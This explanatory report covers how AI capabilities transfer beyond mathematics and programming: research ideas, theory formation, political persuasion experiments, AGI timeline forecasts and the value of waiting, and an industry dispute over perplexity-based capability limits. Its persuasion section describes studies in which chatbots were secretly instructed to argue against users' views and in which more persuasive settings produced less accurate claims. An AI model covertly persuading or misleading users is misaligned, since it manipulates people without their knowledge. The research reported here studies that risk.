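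Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis is a partial counterexample. Earlier in 2026, a member of Anthropic's staff asked a research version of Claude to attempt the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it made progress on a related question. The hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line, and mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them. Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. It had found an easier problem worth solving, though mathematicians had already been studying that problem for decades.

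The best experiment on research ideas compared AI with people in two stages. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto first had specialists in language technology review ideas without knowing who had written them, and the reviewers rated a model's ideas as more novel than experts' ideas. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three randomly assigned ideas of both kinds to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out. When other experts reviewed the finished projects, scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, which eliminated the AI's earlier advantage.

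A grader who sees only a proposal can therefore overrate ideas that sound original, so such grades are a poor reward for training. The model in that experiment is more than two years old, and today's models might do much better. Newer models have improved on benchmarks of research taste, although those benchmarks supply the goal.

Moshkovitz has suggested that mathematics could become "heavenly" for people with vision and creative ideas that AI can check and carry out. That depends on AI staying worse than people at choosing questions. If AI does stay worse, good questions will become the scarce part of research, and a scientist with many of them will get far more done.

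### Forming a new theory

A new theory changes which questions make sense. The most ambitious recent attempt at one involving AI is a quantum theory of gravity by Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works at OpenAI. *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra helped develop several of the calculations and proofs over months, and that physicists disagree about whether the theory holds up. Even if it does, the work would mainly confirm that AI can help an expert work out a theory.

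Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a clearer test. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911, then see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The test would be demanding because nobody in 1911 had yet described gravity as the curvature of space and time. It would not be hopeless, because Einstein had already argued that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts.

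The significance of a pass depends on what the testers ask for. If they ask for a theory that agrees with special relativity and accounts for Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds, they have chosen the question and supplied a numerical check, so the test resembles the stated problems that AI already solves. If they ask only what is wrong with current physics and how to fix it, the system must also recognise that gravity is the place to look. Passing that version would be strong evidence against a plateau in forming theories.

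The system would also have to choose the right theory over its rivals. In 1912 and 1913 the physicist Gunnar Nordström developed a different theory of gravity, which was consistent but implied that gravity doesn't bend light. Astronomers didn't measure the bending until 1919. If the system produced a thousand theories and the testers picked out general relativity, they would be using knowledge that nobody had in 1911. A fair test would require the system to rank its theories and identify which observations could decide between them.

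A single pass could still be luck, or the testers, who know the answer, may have hinted at it through their wording. Reasoning training can also leak hints, because modern physics problems use concepts and notation that came after the cutoff date. Repeating the test with other discoveries and cutoff dates would help. Even several passes in physics might be weak evidence about medicine, since Einstein could get a long way by thought alone, while Warren had to look at stomach tissue through a microscope.

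A failure would be harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a leading model today, so the system might fail because it was weak at physics in general. The testers could check this with exercises from textbooks of the period. If the system solved those easily but made no progress on gravity, that would be some evidence for a plateau, although nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too.

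Attempts so far have used small models. Researchers at the University of Zurich trained Ranke-4B, a family of models with four billion parameters, on historical text with several cutoff dates, the earliest being 1913. They built it mainly to study how people of the time wrote and thought. Michael Hla's *Machina Mirabilis* (2026) came closer to Hassabis's test, using a small model trained on text from before 1900. When Hla described the results of later experiments to it, the model sometimes answered that light consists of definite quantities of energy, or that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Those are real steps towards quantum theory and relativity, but the model was too small to reason reliably, and Hla had chosen experiments that point towards the answers.

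## Persuasion

Persuasion is a good test of transfer because success depends on how other people respond, and researchers can measure that response within minutes by surveying how far people changed their opinions or counting donations to a charity. Mathematics problems and software tests don't require a model to win over a listener, and no program can tell from an argument alone whether it will convince anyone.

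### Measuring a change of mind

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Researchers randomly assign them to a conversation with a chatbot that argues for the statement or to one about a neutral topic, then ask for the rating again. The persuasive effect is the average final rating in the first group minus the average in the second, in percentage points. If the averages are 58 and 50, the effect is 8 points. The second group is necessary because ratings can change for other reasons, such as people thinking harder about the question the second time.

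Some researchers instead report the change in the share of people who support a policy, also in percentage points. The two measures can differ greatly. If everyone moves from 45 to 55, the average rises by 10 points but the share above the midpoint rises by 100. If everyone moves from 60 to 70, the average again rises by 10 points but the share doesn't change. Figures from different experiments are therefore comparable only if they use the same measure.

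### Where the skill comes from

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested several possible sources of persuasive skill separately. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. These are the changes in persuasive effect, on the 0 to 100 scale:

| What changed | Change in points |
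|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | +1.6 |
| A newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, probably of the same size | +3.5 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | +2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | +0.6 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | +2.3 |
| Information about the listener | +0.4 |

The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations made no clear difference.

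The results suggest that targeted training can improve persuasion more than a large increase in general capability does. The gain between the two versions of GPT-4o is harder to classify, because OpenAI's training methods aren't public. The company may have trained the newer version on conversation, or the gain may have carried over from something else. Heavy training on mathematics is unlikely to have caused it, since GPT-4o is not a reasoning model.

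Information about the listener, such as age and political views, helped surprisingly little, given how much people worry about personalised propaganda. Argyle et al. (2025) also found little benefit from tailoring messages or from conversation. In the much larger British experiments, however, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message.

The persuasive models all made many factual claims, and more persuasive settings tended to produce less accurate ones. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was prompted to use facts, compared with 78% with other prompts. The falsehoods don't seem to have helped. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, so the errors are probably a by-product of making so many claims.

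Later experiments found mixed results for the advice to use facts. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same prompt with newer models. The prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect on the share of people taking the model's side from 17 points to 20, but cut GPT-5's from 20 to 11. They also found that models were more persuasive than a real campaign advertisement on immigration, by 20 points to 14, and concluded that recent gains in general capability had made models much more persuasive.

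There is some support for that conclusion. Grok 4 took part in both experiments. GPT-4.1 was level with it in the first, and GPT-5 was about 4 points ahead of it in the second. But the second experiment also included sides that models had not argued in the first, which could account for the change. Comparisons between companies point the other way. According to Import AI (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 was more persuasive than the newer GPT-5.4 in a later set of experiments. That order would be surprising if skill at mathematics and programming carried over strongly to persuasion.

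Developers can also train models for persuasion directly, using a simulated listener instead of a person. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning made a three-billion-parameter model much more persuasive to another model, though leading models were still more persuasive. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a reward for each turn, based on how far the simulated listener's beliefs have moved. The skill carried over to simulated listeners not used in training, which is near transfer. People may not respond to the same arguments, because a simulated listener is a learned grader with its own weaknesses.

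### Debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten British policy issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The people being persuaded weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

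| Persuader | Persuasive effect in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

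The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to messages of human length at human speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across all the groups, the number of claims closely tracked the persuasive effect. But claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters made only about five per conversation and still matched the slowed-down AI.

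So a model can out-persuade experts without understanding people better than they do. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested that understanding more directly. A persuader had to get a listener to choose one of three policies by revealing some facts and holding back others. The listener was a program that answered questions honestly but responded only to facts that mattered to its goals. When the persuader had to find out those goals by asking, people succeeded 29% of the time and OpenAI's o3 only 6%, no better than chance. When the persuader already knew the goals, o3 succeeded 65% of the time and people 22%.

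o3 did better than human persuaders with human listeners even when it had to find out their goals for itself (51% to 34%), though that gap may be due to chance. It could apparently persuade people without first working out what they wanted. o3 dates from 2025, and newer models may be better at asking. If they aren't, their skill at persuasion would be a poor guide to how well they would negotiate, because success in negotiation often depends on learning what the other side wants.

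The strongest evidence that AI can change behaviour as well as opinions comes from a test with real money. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude raised it by 21 pence. But giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier than changing a vote or setting up a monthly payment.

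Skill at changing opinions may not carry over to getting people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which models asked people to sign real petitions. In one experiment, conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 20 percentage points. In another, which covered 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on opinions had almost no correlation (0.05) with the effect on signing. Of eight prompts, the one to use facts was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. However, all eight raised the share who signed by between 16 and 24 points, and such a narrow range makes any relationship hard to detect.

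### Eight weeks of covert argument

Nearly everyone in these experiments had agreed, for pay, to discuss a topic the researchers had chosen. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion while people used a chatbot for their own purposes. First, 3,160 American voters had four weeks to get used to a chatbot built for the study. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. It was instructed to argue briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where the topic came up naturally. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

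The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale combining three questions, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively.

Neither the topic nor a weak model can explain the difference. Both groups discussed the same topic, and in a separate experiment, the two models behind the chatbot moved opinions on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in a single conversation.

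Part of the explanation is that few people received much of the message. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) separate receiving a message from accepting it, which gives a simple formula:

average effect = share of people reached × average effect on those reached

Basic income came up in 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested questions about the economy. The instructions raised the share who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those people was about 0.034/0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, which is still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

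Repeating the argument more often might have persuaded users more, but the evidence for this is weak. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard it 1.9 times on average and were no more persuaded than the bottom third, who heard it 0.8 times. Both averages are very low, so we can infer little from them about the effect of twenty exposures.

Attention probably matters more. The covert chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about basic income in a conversation about something else, while the open one wrote 212 and the user had to respond. Velez and colleagues also tested an intermediate case, paying people to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to favour it. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. Covert persuasion can evidently work when people are paying attention to the topic, although opinions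 about social media may also be easier to change.

The timing of the survey also exaggerates the contrast. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many people had heard the covert argument weeks before the survey. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for the covert argument within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those who heard it was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. A planned second survey could have shown how much of the 21 points lasted, but the team cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

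Other experiments suggest that most of the 21 points would have faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after four and a half months.

Results on basic income may not apply to elections. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people have firm views on it and it comes up in conversations about jobs and money. Abortion came up in only 0.04% of conversations. Entrenched views are harder to change, even in an open conversation. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes an experiment in which six-minute conversations moved support for American presidential candidates by nearly 4 points out of 100. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*,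 a 2025 commentary on that experiment and the large British one, Lisa Argyle judged AI a very good persuader but probably not a superhuman one. The later comparison with debaters supersedes her judgement for written conversations about policy, but not for well-known candidates.

A small effect can still matter if it reaches enough people. If a company could change the minds of 1% of 100 million users, that would be a million people. A campaign that persuaded a million people to complete an open conversation would change the minds of 210,000, most of them only temporarily.

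### Influence over months

Besides persuading someone in a single conversation, a lobbyist or party organiser has to decide whom to approach, keep people's trust over repeated meetings, get many people to act together, and respond when opponents fight back. Feedback on most of this is late and ambiguous, so developers can't train AI for it as easily as for a ten-minute conversation.

It is not yet clear whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. Suppose each monthly conversation adds 10 points and 40% of the total survives until the next, about the share that remained after one month in the 2025 British experiments. The effect would settle at about 17 points just after each conversation and 7 just before the next. But the tenth conversation would probably add less than the first, because the listener would already have heard the best arguments. The covert experiment, which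 used a very low dose, found no sign that the effect grew over eight weeks. *Talk2AI* (2026) presents data from 770 Italians who had persuasive conversations with AI in four waves, which could help show how people's responses change.

Researchers have begun to study trust. Users of the covert chatbot trusted it as much as other users trusted theirs, and used it as often. But they were slightly more likely to say it was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully might therefore lose the users it wanted to influence. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for advice every day for five days, and personalised versions changed how they sought advice and shared information. But five days is short compared with a political campaign, and the chatbots were used to give advice, not to promote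 a cause.

Whether AI can choose whom to persuade is almost untested, because researchers assigned the listeners in all these experiments. The choice would matter, because in the petition experiments AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, but gained signatures mainly from people who did. An organiser who wants signatures this week would therefore need to approach different people from one who wants to change public opinion by next year.

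There is even less evidence on coordination. The nearest test, *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), added a second AI agent to a conversation between a persuader and one person. People rated the persuader as more convincing when the second agent acted persuaded than when it resisted, but neither condition differed clearly from the control. Persuading one person in a conversation is also a very different task from getting a hundred volunteers to turn up, agree on a message and keep working after a setback.

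Listeners also never heard the debaters and the AI argue against each other, although the two sides competed for the largest effect. People in those conversations were almost completely unable to tell which persuaders were giving them false information, but a rival with time to check the claims could have told them.

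## What to commit to now when the timeline is uncertain

The evidence doesn't rule out any of the three hypotheses about transfer, but governments and companies have to decide how to prepare before researchers know which is right. They can express their uncertainty as a timeline, a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated level of capability. In the hypothetical examples below, that level is outperforming human experts at nearly all intellectual work, and "arrival" is the date when AI first reaches it.

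### From hypotheses to a timeline

A forecaster can estimate the chance of arrival by a given date under each hypothesis, then average the three chances, weighted by her confidence in each hypothesis:

chance by date t = w_B × P_B(t) + w_L × P_L(t) + w_P × P_P(t)

B, L and P stand for broad transfer, lag and plateau. The first three rows of the table give invented chances of arrival by the end of each year. The last three rows combine these chances for three forecasters with different weights. Each forecaster's weights add up to 1.

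| | 2028 | 2032 | 2036 | 2040 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad transfer | 60% | 95% | 99% | 100% | 2028 |
| Lag | 10% | 60% | 85% | 95% | 2032 |
| Plateau | 2% | 8% | 16% | 28% | after 2040 |
| Ana (25% broad, 45% lag, 30% plateau) | 20% | 53% | 68% | 76% | 2032 |
| Ben (25% broad, 15% lag, 60% plateau) | 18% | 38% | 47% | 56% | 2038 |
| Carla (10% broad, 60% lag, 30% plateau) | 13% | 48% | 66% | 75% | 2033 |

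Ben thinks a plateau is twice as likely as Ana does, so his median is six years later than hers. But Ana puts the chance of arrival by 2028 at 20% and Ben puts it at 18%, because most of that chance comes from broad transfer, on which they agree. Carla's median is within a year of Ana's, yet she thinks arrival by 2028 is more than a third less likely than Ana does. For a decision that depends on what happens by 2028, Carla's forecast therefore differs most from the other two, even though Ben's median is the outlier.

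Limits on computing power can also concentrate a forecast's probability in two separate periods. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, argues that much of AI's progress comes from companies buying more chips, and that they can't continue at the current rate much beyond 2030 because it would cost trillions of dollars. Very capable AI might therefore arrive during the build-up, or many years later after slow gains in efficiency. A median that falls between the two periods is unstable because little probability lies there. Ben has only about 10 points of probability between 2032 and 2036, so moving 5 points from early dates to late ones would shift his median by about two years.

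### Forecasts in late 2026

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company NVIDIA, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. Neither gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. Other people's forecasts are more useful because they specify what would have to exist for them to come true.

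Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, distinguishes minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from full AGI, which covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*). He gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it. By 25 November 2026 he had provisionally raised the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 to 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. Even on this forecast, AI that can form new theories might not arrive until the early 2030s.

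The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

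This forecast rests mainly on METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. Among the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. But the model had given those futures a very low probability, and the group could offer only preliminary explanations for such a large error. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. METR's estimate also applies to well-specified tasks, so the forecast still depends on AI's research judgement keeping up.

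In a conversation published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. The AI researcher Ege Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, was more sceptical and gave about 20%. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that society needs a plan either way.

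*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in the first three months of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of the change came from new measurements, but he had also cut the 80% time horizon he thought such AI would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Anyone who had tied a plan to his median would have had to bring the deadline forward by more than a year.

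### How earlier forecasts turned out

Todd compared forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. Most had been too slow, his own included:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
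| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a problem like a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

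The public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, people would have predicted progress quite well by assuming that whatever those leaders expected within six months would take six to eighteen months. Events moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which made that scenario one of the more accurate forecasts.

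This record is a good reason to take early dates seriously, but it doesn't justify adding a fixed correction to every forecast. The misses weren't independent, since many forecasters failed to expect the same speed-up to continue. The largest misses were in mathematics and programming, where results are easy to check. Most forecasters had expected little effect on total employment or economic output by now, and they were right.

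Some people have also expected too much progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled that there had seemed to be good arguments for very fast progress, which might have raised time horizons to eight hours by August 2025. Progress was instead perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

Corrections can overshoot too. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. In March, she called that forecast much too low and guessed more than 100 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's figure for public models in November was up to 27 hours. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is rough, but the January forecast may turn out closer than the correction.

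### What waiting is worth

Suppose an official can spend 10 units preparing for very capable AI now, or wait. If she waits, she loses nothing if it arrives much later, but loses 60 units if it arrives soon, because she will be unprepared. If the chance that it arrives soon is p, her average loss from waiting is 60p. Preparing is better when 60p is more than 10, so when p is above one sixth, or about 17%.

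If "near" means by the end of 2028, Ana (20%) and Ben (18%) should prepare now and Carla (13%) should wait. The calculation doesn't use the median. Erdil's 20% and Kokotajlo's 50% would both justify preparing, even though their most likely dates are more than a decade apart.

The threshold changes if the official can learn more before deciding. Suppose she could watch AI's progress for a year, find out whether arrival is near, and prepare in a hurry at a cost of 25 only if it is. Waiting would cost 25p on average, so she should prepare now only if p is above 40%. At 20%, preparing now costs 10 and waiting costs an average of 5. If she had to make a final choice now, her lowest expected cost would be 10, so the option value, or the value of keeping the choice open until she knows more, is 5.

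Option value matters more when an action is hard to undo. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop wild land before people know how much they will value it. A valley left alone this year can still become a reservoir next year, but nobody can turn the reservoir back into the same valley. Arrow and Fisher showed that this favours waiting, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry reached a similar result that year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* and called it the "irreversibility effect". Someone who replaces each uncertain benefit with its average, and ignores what she will learn later, will make irreversible choices too often.

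Preparing for AI can be hard to reverse as well. Companies reorganise around a licensing system, officials build careers in it, and the firms that already hold licences lobby to keep it. Suppose this adds 20 units of cost if arrival turns out to be far off. Preparing now then costs 10 if arrival is near and 30 if it is far, and the official needs a much higher chance of near arrival to justify it:

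| | She can't prepare later | She can prepare later for 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to reverse | 17% | 40% |
| Hard to reverse | 38% | 67% |

The right-hand column assumes that the warning always comes in time. If it came too late half the time, the average loss from waiting when arrival was near would be 42.5 (half of 25 plus half of 60), and the threshold for easily reversed preparation would fall from 40% to 24%. How much warning to expect depends partly on transfer. Under the lag hypothesis, progress in mathematics and programming comes a couple of years before similar progress elsewhere, but under broad transfer there might be almost no warning.

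Waiting can also close off choices. A company that publishes a model's parameters can't recall the copies, and a government can't recover two years it could have spent training inspectors. The irreversibility effect favours whichever course keeps more choices open, so it can be a reason for restraint by AI companies as well as a reason to avoid hasty laws.

The official may be able to do part of the work now, by drafting the rules and choosing the inspectors without passing a law. Suppose this costs 2 units and cuts the cost of preparing later from 25 to 12. If the warning always comes in time, this choice has the lowest expected cost for any p between about 15% and 67%, so Ana and Ben should both do the drafting now and put off the law.

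### Which timeline to plan for

Researchers and funders face a related choice, because the work that helps most if AI arrives in 2028 differs from the work that helps most if it arrives in 2040. Improving the monitoring of today's AI agents could help within months, while training graduate students or founding an international agency takes years to produce results.

Owen Cotton-Barratt makes the best-known case for giving early arrival extra weight in *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* (2015). People have much less time to work on a risk that arrives early than on one that arrives late, and each extra person tends to add less than the one before. If more people will join the field later, work aimed at early arrival is therefore worth more than its probability alone suggests.

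Suppose a funder can pay for 100 researcher-years, and the benefit in each scenario grows with the logarithm of the total work done on it, so that each doubling helps equally. She gives near arrival a 30% chance. If nobody else ever works on the problem, she should split her money in proportion to the probabilities, 30 researcher-years for near arrival and 70 for far. But if others will later add 200 researcher-years to the far scenario, she should keep funding near arrival until the next researcher-year would help equally in either scenario. With x for the amount that goes to near arrival, that happens when

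0.3/x = 0.7/(300 − x)

which gives x = 90. Near arrival should get 90% of the money even though it has only a 30% chance.

Planning for a later date makes more sense if work done in a hurry has little effect. If AI arrives in eighteen months, a parliament may not have time to pass a law, and a researcher new to the field may have only just become useful. Toby Ord argued in *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014) that people see distant problems poorly, so they waste less effort if they wait until the details are clearer. But he also argued that some work does more good the earlier it happens, such as steering a field in a better direction, improving one's own skills and recruiting others.

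Suppose someone can spend three years either doing research or training ten new researchers who will each work for a decade. Research produces three researcher-years whenever AI arrives. Training produces nothing if AI arrives within those three years and 100 researcher-years if it arrives after thirteen. If the later date has a 70% chance and the earlier one 30%, training produces 70 researcher-years on average. Each year of work adds less in a larger field, but probably at least a twentieth as much, so training is probably still the better choice.

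A project's value for a given scenario is the scenario's probability multiplied by how much the project would improve the outcome there. There is very little evidence about the size of that improvement, so people who agree on the probabilities can still disagree about what to work on.

While the timeline is uncertain, it is sensible to have some people planning for each date, but not everyone needs to divide their time. An inspection agency with half the staff it needs may be useless, and a civil servant who can change a safety standard this year has different opportunities from a student who will finish a doctorate in 2031. Individuals can specialise while funders watch the overall balance, which can tip too far towards early dates because urgent projects attract attention, or too far towards late ones because universities and ministries are slow to change direction.

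### The cost of committing too early

The most obvious downside of committing early is wasted work. In 2015 a safety researcher could reasonably have expected advanced AI to come from systems that learned by playing games. Some of the research based on that expectation turned out to have little to do with language models, which learn from text.

Credibility is harder to replace. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. Critics dismissed the delay as publicity, and OpenAI released the model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone who warns about an unlikely danger risks losing credibility in this way. If Ana correctly says there is a 20% chance that general long-horizon capability will arrive by the end of 2028, there is still an 80% chance that it won't and people will remember her as an alarmist.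 Publishing the probability helps, as long as readers remember it along with the date.

Early rules can also fit the wrong technology. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Later that year, developers released reasoning models, which they had greatly improved by having them compute for longer while answering. The training threshold doesn't count that computation. The European Commission can change the threshold, which makes the mistake easier to correct. Legislators can get a similar benefit by making a law expire after three years unless they renew it.

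### Commitments that wait for a trigger

A conditional commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if someone observes a stated capability or risk. For example, a company might promise to let outside inspectors into its laboratories once its AI can do a month of research without help. People who disagree about when that will happen can all sign such a promise, because those who expect a plateau think it will be little burden and those who expect broad transfer think it will soon take effect.

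The trigger for action has to come early enough to leave time to prepare. Suppose a government needs eighteen months to recruit and train inspectors, and wants them ready when AI can do software tasks that take a person 800 hours, or about twenty working weeks. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons would double five times in those eighteen months, growing 32-fold. The government would have to start when the horizon reached 25 hours, which public models have already passed.

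A trigger also needs a measure that tracks the right kind of capability. If the plateau hypothesis is right, a mathematics test would activate the trigger too soon, because AI can prove great theorems while remaining poor at running an organisation. A test of one judgement task might miss a dangerous improvement in another. In late 2026 the leading AI companies began to argue publicly about which measure to use.

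### The dispute over perplexity

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity restates the loss from pretraining:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

Perplexity falls as a model's predictions improve. An average loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, as if the model were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that AI's many skills mostly draw on pretraining. It publishes OpenAI's own figures and suggests shared limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI's behaviour well enough.

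Perplexity has advantages as a trigger. Text covers far more subjects than any set of benchmarks, and perplexity won't stop showing progress because a model has reached a perfect score, as often happens with tests. But some unpredictability in text is unavoidable, and nobody knows how much. If the lowest possible loss is 0.8, a fall from 1.0 to 0.9 removes half of the avoidable error, but if the lowest possible loss is 0.2, the same fall removes an eighth.

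Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They described perplexity as OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. The proposal therefore lacked most of the details needed to make it a commitment.

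Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. But he objected to using it as the basis for a limit, because loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and because such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

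Kaplan gives a strong example of how pretraining loss can miss differences in capability. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gap came from reinforcement learning. If those scores are from the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the best score has been rising by 14 points a year, the gap is about a year and a half of progress.

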